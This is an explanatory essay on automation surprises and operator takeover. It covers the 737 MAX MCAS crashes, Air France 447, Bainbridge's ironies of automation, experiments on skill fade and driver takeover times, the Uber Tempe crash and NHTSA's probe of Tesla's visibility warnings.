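On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker activated and stayed on, warning of a stall that was not happening. Other alerts indicated that the crew's two sets of instruments disagreed on airspeed and altitude. The faulty sensor caused all of these warnings, but none identified it. The alert for a disagreement between the left and right angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about four-fifths of the MAX fleet.

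The crew already had a serious problem before MCAS activated. The captain asked the first officer for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it. At the first officer's suggestion, they retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off, and this made MCAS active. Neither pilot knew MCAS existed, because Boeing had not described it in their manuals or training.

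After the first nose-down trim, the captain trimmed back and ordered the flaps out again. Extending the flaps happened to disable MCAS, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. The crew retracted them again about two minutes later, and the voice transcript does not show why.

Over the next six minutes MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times. The captain trimmed back each time and kept the aircraft flying, but never mentioned the corrections aloud. He then asked the first officer to take control. The aircraft was in trim at that moment, so it would have felt normal to someone who did not know about the corrections. The first officer trimmed back too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

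The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew saw that it was trimming by itself, and the captain disconnected the trim motor with two cut-out switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The pilots trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer after landing about the disagreement alerts and a warning light, but its account does not mention him reporting the uncommanded trim.

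Indonesia's final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), covers the certification of MCAS, the replacement of the sensor, the airline's handling of earlier faults and the crew's actions. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Euronews (2019) summed up the findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. MCAS therefore does not fully explain the accident, though without it a bad sensor would have caused only false warnings.

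### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots of the danger and reminded them of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to trim back, use the cut-out switches and then trim by hand.

On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 tried to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right. The automated system MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back part of this, and five seconds later MCAS started again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then operated the cut-out switches.

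The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The crew had to keep pulling on their columns to hold the nose up, and could move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. The wheel drives the stabiliser through cables, against the force of the air on the tail. That force grows roughly with the square of the speed, so flying 40% faster almost doubles it. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel far enough.

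The pilots could keep pulling back on the control column, or restore the electric trim and risk reactivating MCAS. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up movements of the electric trim, which indicates that the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

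This crew knew of MCAS and had identified the right switches, so ignorance cannot explain this crash the way it helps explain the Lion Air crash. The procedure depended on the order and timing of its steps. Trimming back fully before using the switches would have kept the aircraft flyable, but using them too early left a load that the crew could not remove by hand.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

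When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force immediately, and use the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. On this basis it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models.

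Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not have to make sense of a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments at the same time, as the airline crews did.

The procedure was also a poor match for what MCAS did. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* unwanted trim as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped when a pilot used the thumb switches and restarted after a five-second pause, so each correction seemed to work for a moment.

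None of the three crews with a faulty sensor responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely used the cut-out switches only after several rounds of trim. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), described the gap between assumption and response. Boeing had relied on a quick response from pilots when it rated the hazard. Because a hazard's rating determines the requirements for equipment, procedures and training, the rating then made it seem less necessary to prepare them.

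The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not operate if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, so a stuck reading cannot activate it repeatedly. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always hold the nose up with the column alone. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with a working sensor-disagreement alert and new simulator training for pilots.

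### Air France Flight 447

Pilots can also work against automation that only gives warnings. At Nagoya, as the aircraft pitched up, the stall warning sounded for two seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was stalling. The speed had dropped below 75 knots, and the computer treated angle-of-attack readings below that speed as invalid. The warning came back 13 seconds later, when the aircraft was diving and gaining speed. The Japanese investigators described the interrupted warning but did not include it among their twelve causes.

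On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

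On this aircraft the stall warning needed a measured speed of at least 60 knots. In the stall the air met the tubes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below that limit. The warning then responded to the pilot's actions in a confusing way:

| Pilot's action | Measured speed | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the nose up | Below 60 knots | Far too high | Silent |
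| Begins to lower the nose | Rises above 60 knots | Still too high | Sounds |
| Raises the nose again | Falls below 60 knots | Far too high | Silent |
| Keeps the nose down until the aircraft recovers | Well above 60 knots | Normal | Silent |

Lowering the nose was correct, but it brought the warning back, and pulling up silenced it again. To recover, the pilot would have had to keep the nose down even though this seemed to cause the warning.

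It is uncertain how much this influenced the crew. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning aloud. It had sounded continuously for almost a minute before it first stopped, so they had failed to respond to a correct warning before they received any misleading ones. Startle may have contributed to that failure. The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, but it removed the signal that could have helped the crew recover.

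No system worked against the pilot on this flight. Breaking Defense wrote that the automation worked exactly as designed, but that the design may have been the problem.

### Is "wrong, strong and silent" one problem or several?

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats the MAX accidents as an example of a general danger. It starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine can act correctly according to its model and still do harm. Dekker and Woods argue that this becomes dangerous when the machine has high authority, gives little feedback and is hard to redirect. Woods (2025) has since applied the idea to AI agents.

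Their description fits some of these cases better than others:

| Case | Wrong about the situation? | Strong? | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interflug | No; the crew had selected a go-around | Yes; the stabiliser overpowered the elevator | Yes; the trim gave no audible warning |
| China Airlines 140 | Only about what the crew wanted | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
| 737 MAX | Yes; the sensor was false | Yes; MCAS kept trimming | Partly; the trim wheel turned, but no alert named the cause |
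| Air France 447 | Yes; the measured speed was false | No; the autopilot disconnected | Yes; the stall warning stopped |

The MAX is the closest match. On the two Airbus flights, the autopilot had accurate information about the aircraft but could not detect that the pilot now wanted something different. If that also counted as a wrong model of the world, the term could cover almost any disagreement between a pilot and a machine. An accident can develop in a similar way when the automation gives up control instead of keeping it, as on Air France 447.

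The rival view is that these were ordinary design faults, which engineers could have fixed without a general theory. An autopilot should disconnect when a pilot resists it. Software that can push the nose down should check more than one sensor. A stall warning should not stop because the aircraft is flying too slowly. Engineers eventually made some of these changes.

Dekker and Woods reply that organisations deal with the danger one case at a time, so it keeps recurring. The Airbus history supports them. The 1988 modification did not cover go-around mode, in which the next two incidents happened. The 1993 modification did not cover go-arounds below 400 feet, where the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission warned that the same build-up was still possible. After Nagoya, the NTSB recommended that the autopilots of the A300 and A310 disconnect when the pilot applies force to the controls,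 in every mode and at any height, and that crews receive a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moves. The recommendation covered only those two Airbus models, and more than 20 years later Boeing introduced a function that moved the stabiliser against the pilot's pull.

Yet the 737 already had a general safeguard against that, a switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing disabled it for MCAS because it would have stopped MCAS from working, much as Airbus had silenced the trim horn because it sounded too often. Both companies removed an ordinary safeguard to solve a different problem and did not give pilots an adequate replacement. This supports Dekker and Woods's point that designers should examine the pilots and all the automation together, but it also supports the rival view that well-understood engineering would have been enough.

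Some of their argument goes further than the evidence. They call the risk inescapable and growing, but base this on accidents they selected because automation had gone wrong. Such cases cannot show how often strong, quiet automation works well or prevents a crash. They also write that MCAS was not part of the safety case for the MAX, whereas the NTSB describes a formal hazard assessment that included MCAS and tested it with pilots. The assessment was inadequate because it left out the sensor failure and that failure's other effects.

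They make a stronger case when they object to judging crews by an escape route that is visible afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to an accident even when that person had limited control over the automation. The crew on Lion Air's previous flight found a way out, but that does not show that other crews would find it in time. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches and still crashed.

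The two views lead to much the same practical advice. Dekker and Woods want developers to treat misbehaving automation with high authority as a leading hazard in every risk analysis and test programme. The NTSB, without relying on their theory, recommended that the FAA have manufacturers reassess their assumptions about how pilots respond, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the board wanted this done for most other passenger aircraft as well as the MAX.

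## Why taking over after long monitoring is hard

The pilots whom Boeing expected to respond quickly to MCAS were already flying by hand when it activated. An operator who has only been monitoring, by contrast, may have to find out what the system has been doing, remember how to do the task by hand, and then do it in the time left. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when long monitoring has reduced their awareness of the situation or their skill at manual control.

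Several different problems can make a takeover late or clumsy:

- Loss of awareness means the operator no longer has an up-to-date picture of the situation. This can happen to a skilled person within one shift.
- Loss of skill develops over months or years without practice, and paying attention on the day does not restore it.
- Excessive trust, or complacency, leads an operator to check less because the system has always worked.
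- Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. It can briefly disrupt even an attentive operator who has been flying by hand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in 1983, mainly for chemical plants and similar industries. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators with the tasks they don't know how to automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Operators used to get the practice they needed for those two tasks by doing the work that the machine now does.

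In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Skill in judging when and how much to adjust a control fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator may then be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. This can start a cascade even if the machine does nothing else unexpected.

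Operators' knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have this time and has to make the first decisions with very little information.

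The operator also cannot easily stay ready by watching. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm had to take over this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

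Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. Engineers often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and faster. The operator can then judge only whether the results look acceptable, which is hard if human judgement was not good enough for the task.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so don't get the regular practice that operators get in a plant with frequent alarms.

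This short theoretical paper drew on studies of skill and vigilance, but it did not compare the same operators before and after automation. The half-hour limit comes from tasks that give people very little to do, so it may not apply directly to a cockpit, where pilots also talk to air traffic control and manage the flight.

### Which skills fade

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested part of Bainbridge's argument on 16 airline pilots. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

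The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

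Bainbridge had expected both manual and thinking skills to decline. If thinking skills fade first, an airline that only checks how smoothly its pilots fly by hand could miss the more serious loss. But the sample was small, and the study cannot show how well pilots will fly if they have used automation heavily throughout their careers.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation takes away operators' practice and awareness, then the more work the system was doing, the more trouble they should have after it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that three of them co-wrote.

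An automated system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry the action out. Its degree of automation (DOA) is higher if it takes over more of these stages or does more within one of them. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment has a higher DOA than one that only suggests a diagnosis.

The 18 studies measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study twice, once by degree of automation and once by result. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, tau is the share of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It runs from +1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal, and 0 means no overall relationship.

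| Result | Studies | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine use is well supported, but the harm after a breakdown is less certain because only nine studies measured it and the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they predicted. If they had tested for effects in either direction, only the routine benefit would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

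Operators seemed to handle breakdowns much worse once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Six studies compared systems on either side of that boundary. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The pattern is plausible, because people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation.

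Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Only three of the studies used experts in realistic simulations, such as air traffic control.

### The dispute over control rooms

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. A computer system helped the operators carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, and had to deal with faults such as a valve that failed to close.

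More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling these faults, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their model, because the fault was in a valve and the computer system helping the operators kept working. Automation that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault elsewhere. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the system itself to shut down, recommend a wrong step or fail to report something important.

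They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the trend the model predicts.

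Given these objections, the control-room study does not refute the lumberjack effect. It is evidence against the broader idea that more automation leaves operators worse at dealing with any kind of trouble. The meta-analysis included too few professionals to establish how large the effect is in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues partly acknowledged this when they called its application to such settings an open question.

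In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning made a more fundamental objection. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. On this view, more laboratory data would not let researchers predict how nuclear plant operators will perform. They prefer to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. This avoids a doubtful generalisation from students to experts, but it makes the principles harder to test, because many things change at once in realistic work.

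In 2024 the dispute turned to what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of such failures. A commentator welcomed it as a guide for future research, including research on displays that make automation easier to understand, but objected that some definitions overlapped and that it did not separate causes from effects. The commentator also recommended Bayesian statistics for studies like the control-room experiment, because they can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect, whereas a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few crews.

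In a typical laboratory study of automation failure, the automation stops working or gives wrong advice. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 and the Interflug A310, however, the automation kept following its rules. Experiments that count only breakdowns as failures are little help in explaining how crews respond in cases like these, where the system may counteract the operator's inputs.

### Surprise in trained pilots

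Operators can respond badly even when their skills are fresh. Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but in training they often know which emergency is coming. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested whether knowing this in advance affects how well they respond.

In a simulator, eighteen airline pilots dealt with three standard training events: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in the familiar form used in training and in less predictable circumstances, as might happen on a real flight. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

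Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots recovered from an expected and an unexpected stall in a simulator. They had more difficulty following the recommended recovery steps when the stall was unexpected.

Because the same pilots took part in both conditions, a general lack of skill cannot explain these results. The pilots knew what to do, but first they had to recognise the situation, and practising a known response does little to prepare them for that.

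The experiments do not show how much of the difficulty came from startle. A loud alarm may startle a pilot even when they expect it, and a pilot who slowly realises that the aircraft is not descending may be surprised without being startled. Startle usually passes within seconds, but surprise lasts until the pilot finds an explanation that fits. On Air France Flight 447, startle might help explain the first abrupt control movements, but it is a weaker explanation for several minutes of nose-up commands.

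Simulator experiments probably understate the effect of surprise, because the pilots expect something to go wrong and know they are in no danger. The experiments also include little of the long, uneventful monitoring that precedes many real takeovers, so they cannot show how surprise combines with being out of the loop.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers more often in cars than in aircraft. In a typical experiment, a driver sits in a simulator, often reading or using a phone, while the car drives itself. The car then signals the driver to take over, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or press a button.

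Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 such studies. Average takeover times for groups of drivers ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers took over faster when:

- the situation was more urgent;
- they were not holding a device or doing something that required them to look away from the road;
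- the warning used sound or vibration as well as, or instead of, a visual signal;
- they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

Because earlier takeovers improve performance, averages from repeated trials probably overstate how well a driver would respond after using the system for months without having to intervene. Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but a fast response may be poor, since a driver can grab the wheel within a second without checking the next lane.

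In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took over when they felt ready, with no emergency, and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds. The average is therefore little help in deciding how much warning to give, because a warning that suits the average driver will come too late for many others.

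Most of these experiments also leave out most of the detection time in a cascade's time budget, because the car alerts the driver when to take over. With systems that require constant supervision, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), drivers have to notice many problems themselves.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting findings on how much attention drivers of partially automated cars give to the road. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not. Findings also differed on whether partial automation changed drivers' mental workload.

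### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The system detects Herzberg but does not recognise a pedestrian |
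| 1.2 seconds before | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back its emergency response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

For several seconds the system kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. During that second the system did not warn the operator.

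The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that the operator had been looking at the phone until about a second before impact. The agency named this distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

This was mainly a failure of monitoring. There is little sign that the operator had forgotten how to brake, and startle cannot explain the inattention before the alert. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than the half hour Bainbridge gave as the limit of effective attention. The NTSB instead pointed to complacency, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it.

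Uber had also removed safeguards, which made the operator's job more important. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the self-driving system was in control, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator had to spot every hazard that the system missed, without a colleague or an early warning. Such a design depends on a person doing what Bainbridge had called humanly impossible. Looking at a phone makes the task harder, but it would have been difficult even without one.

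### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

A driver supervising an automated car must also judge when conditions are too difficult for it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can impair them. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this software in October 2024, after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost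 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning immediately before impact is useless to a driver who needs even the average 2.7 seconds to take over. Drivers might notice fog or glare themselves, but they cannot see how well the cameras are working. If the car is still steering smoothly, the lack of a warning may even reassure them. Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. Here only the driver could, and the driver has been told to expect an alarm.

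On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six more recent incidents for study. The Associated Press reported that this raised the possibility of a recall. Tesla had begun work on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

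In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla why the company had changed the visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The experiments on takeover times suggest that removing the chime would tend to slow drivers' responses, especially if they were looking elsewhere.

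The letter also asks whether 15 public statements about the system were accurate, including a company post saying that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such statements may think the car can handle fog and see no reason to prepare to take over. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise the car.

NHTSA has not established that the system is defective. Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not show how often the warnings fail, and NHTSA has not compared the system's crash rate with that of people driving by hand in the same conditions. There may have been more crashes, because Tesla said that limitations in its data kept it from identifying them consistently. The published documents also do not establish where the drivers were looking or what they believed.

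NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passed between the system detecting poor visibility, alerting the driver and disengaging. These times would show how long drivers had to respond. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

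## How often surprises occur and how far they explain accidents

Nobody has counted how often Tesla's visibility warnings work, and research on automation surprises in aviation faces the same difficulty. Accident reports describe the surprises that ended badly, but to judge how dangerous surprises are, researchers also need to know how many ended harmlessly.

### Three surprises a year

One of the few estimates of how often surprises occur in routine flying comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. De Boer and Hurts recruited the pilots through the pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. Just over half were captains, and the median pilot had 7,500 hours of experience and flew 28 flights a month, according to *Models of Automation surprise*, which uses the same survey. De Boer and Hurts asked the pilots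 to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event.

On average, pilots experienced about three surprises a year, or roughly one per hundred flights at 28 flights a month. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

Many of the surprises were slight. One pilot said that entering a new approach into the flight management system while already flying an approach can make the aircraft turn back towards the starting point. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

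Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an "undesired aircraft state", the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. At three surprises a year, a 10% chance of such a state works out to about one every three years. De Boer and Hurts put the interval between reportable events at one to three years per pilot. Only one surprise led to aircraft damage, which is too few to estimate a rate.

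These figures depend on pilots' memories, and pilots probably forget harmless surprises sooner than alarming ones. The true rate may therefore be higher than three a year, and the share with consequences may be lower than 10%. Pilots who remembered a notable surprise may also have been more willing to answer.

Surprises are much rarer than missed mode changes. According to Boeing research cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), pilots fail to detect 30–40% of the changes that the mode display highlights. In the simulated flights between Amsterdam and London, the mode changed about 43 times per flight. A pilot who flew 28 such flights a month would encounter more than 14,000 changes a year and miss nearly 5,000. This rough calculation combines figures from different aircraft and studies, but it suggests that the great majority of missed changes never surprise anyone, usually because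 the aircraft goes on doing what the pilot wants.

### What accident reviews count

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviews 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all since the FAA's 1996 study. The working group also used 734 voluntary reports that American pilots and controllers filed between 2001 and 2007, and summary data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which a trained observer sat in the cockpit.

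Reviewers coded each accident and incident on a form that listed possible errors, threats, design problems and training problems. They did not investigate the events again, but relied on what the original investigators or the pilots had written. The main results for the accidents were:

| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in handling the aircraft manually | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the loop | Over 50% |
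| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness | Over 50% |
| Error in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

The shares add up to more than 200% because one accident can have several factors. They cover only accidents that involved flight path management, so the table's 27% for mode errors is not a share of all airline accidents.

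These figures depend heavily on how broadly the reviewers defined each category. "Manual handling" included failing to monitor the aircraft's speed, mismanaging the autothrottle and not taking control after the autopilot had disconnected, so a crew that let an autothrottle slow the aircraft too far could count as having made a manual error. The 27% figure for mode errors is also uncertain. It amounts to seven of the 26 accidents, but an appendix to the same report lists only two mode selection errors in the accidents, possibly because it counts kinds of error instead of accidents.

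The source of the records affects the figures as much as the categories do. Observers noted a malfunction on 20% of ordinary flights, but malfunctions featured in only 15% of the accidents and in more than half of the major incidents. Many major incidents are recorded because something malfunctioned and the crew coped, while the accidents in this review are those in which the crew had trouble controlling the flight path, often without any malfunction. The figures therefore don't show that malfunctions make accidents less likely.

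Voluntary reports have their own bias. About 60% of the 734 reports involved an error in using the flight management computer, but reviewers had found the reports by searching for keywords about automation, and pilots have many reasons to file a report or not. A DC-9 captain quoted by Rosenkrans reported that the first officer had accidentally disengaged altitude hold while cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe. An alert sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too high. This was an automation surprise, but nobody knows how many similar ones went unreported.

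The working group's data did not support the expectation that particular types of error common in minor incidents would also be common in accidents. Safety analysts often expect this because they treat incidents as the base of an iceberg or pyramid with accidents at the top. One reason the data did not fit is that some errors have better defences than others. For instance, air traffic controllers watch for aircraft that stray sideways, so these errors may be common in the incident files without causing many accidents.

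In 2025 Du and colleagues mined accident databases and built a Bayesian network to look for the causes of automation surprises. Such a network links factors such as training, workload and mode errors by conditional probabilities, which show how likely one factor is when others are present. It can reveal combinations that do not appear in a simple list of percentages. They describe a cascade in which unexpected behaviour by the automation raises the pilots' workload, which may lead to further surprises. They also conclude that a model of how pilots and automation interact makes pilots more aware of automation safety, but showing that would take evidence from pilots who had used such a model as well as accident records.

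No analysis of accident databases alone can say how much a surprise raises the risk of an accident. By Bayes' theorem:

P(accident | surprise) = P(surprise | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(surprise)

The files supply the first term on the right, the share of accidents that involved a surprise. The last term, the share of all flights that involve one, has to come from somewhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a million ends in an accident and that 30% of accidents involve a surprise. The answer then depends almost entirely on how common surprises are:

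| | If 1% of flights involve a surprise | If 30% of flights involve a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million flights with a surprise | 30 | 1 |
| Accidents per million flights without one | 0.7 | 1 |

The accident files would look the same whether flights with a surprise were about 40 times as likely to end in an accident or surprises made no difference. The Dutch survey points towards the first possibility, but it counted surprises that pilots remembered. Accident investigators may count any mismatch between what the crew expected and what the system did, including slight ones that a pilot on an ordinary flight would soon forget.

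### The accidents that did not happen

Accident statistics leave out most of what crews and automation do well. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) covers commercial jets since 1958 and counts accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. Such a count omits cases in which a crew noticed and corrected a wrong mode or a terrain warning prevented a crash.

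The working group looked for records of crews' successes and found only one source that deliberately collected them, the cockpit observations. These showed that only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it in the flight management system. On the rest, pilots adapted to something, such as a new clearance from air traffic control. Reports on major incidents could have provided more examples, since a pilot's action often kept the incident from becoming an accident, but they rarely described in detail what the crew had done right.

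A count of destroyed aircraft can include celebrated successes, such as US Airways Flight 1549. In January 2009 the Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds, and the captain ditched it in the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that this decision gave those on board the best chance of surviving, and that the automatic protection against flying at too high an angle of attack had helped.

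Airline flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American partnership of government and industry, set out in 1998 to cut the country's airline fatality rate by 80% within a decade, and in 2007 it reported an 83% reduction. The working group partly credited automated systems, along with more reliable engines, better procedures, better training and the sharing of safety data. Because these changes overlapped, the overall rate does not isolate automation's contribution.

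"Automation" also covers very different devices. Terrain and collision warnings alert pilots to a danger, but the pilots still fly the aircraft. The success of these warnings is weak evidence on whether an autopilot needs 25 modes, roughly the number Boeing researchers counted on a typical airliner in 2004.

A fleet can have a good safety record and still regularly have accidents involving automation. Suppose a fleet would have had 100 accidents without automation, and automation prevents 90 of them but causes five new ones. The total falls to 15, of which a third involve automation. Someone who read only the accident reports would see a growing automation problem, which would be invisible in the accident rate alone.

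### Operators, automation or coordination

Researchers still disagree about whether automation surprises come mainly from operator error, from too much automation or, as Woods and Sarter argue, from poor coordination between crew and machine.

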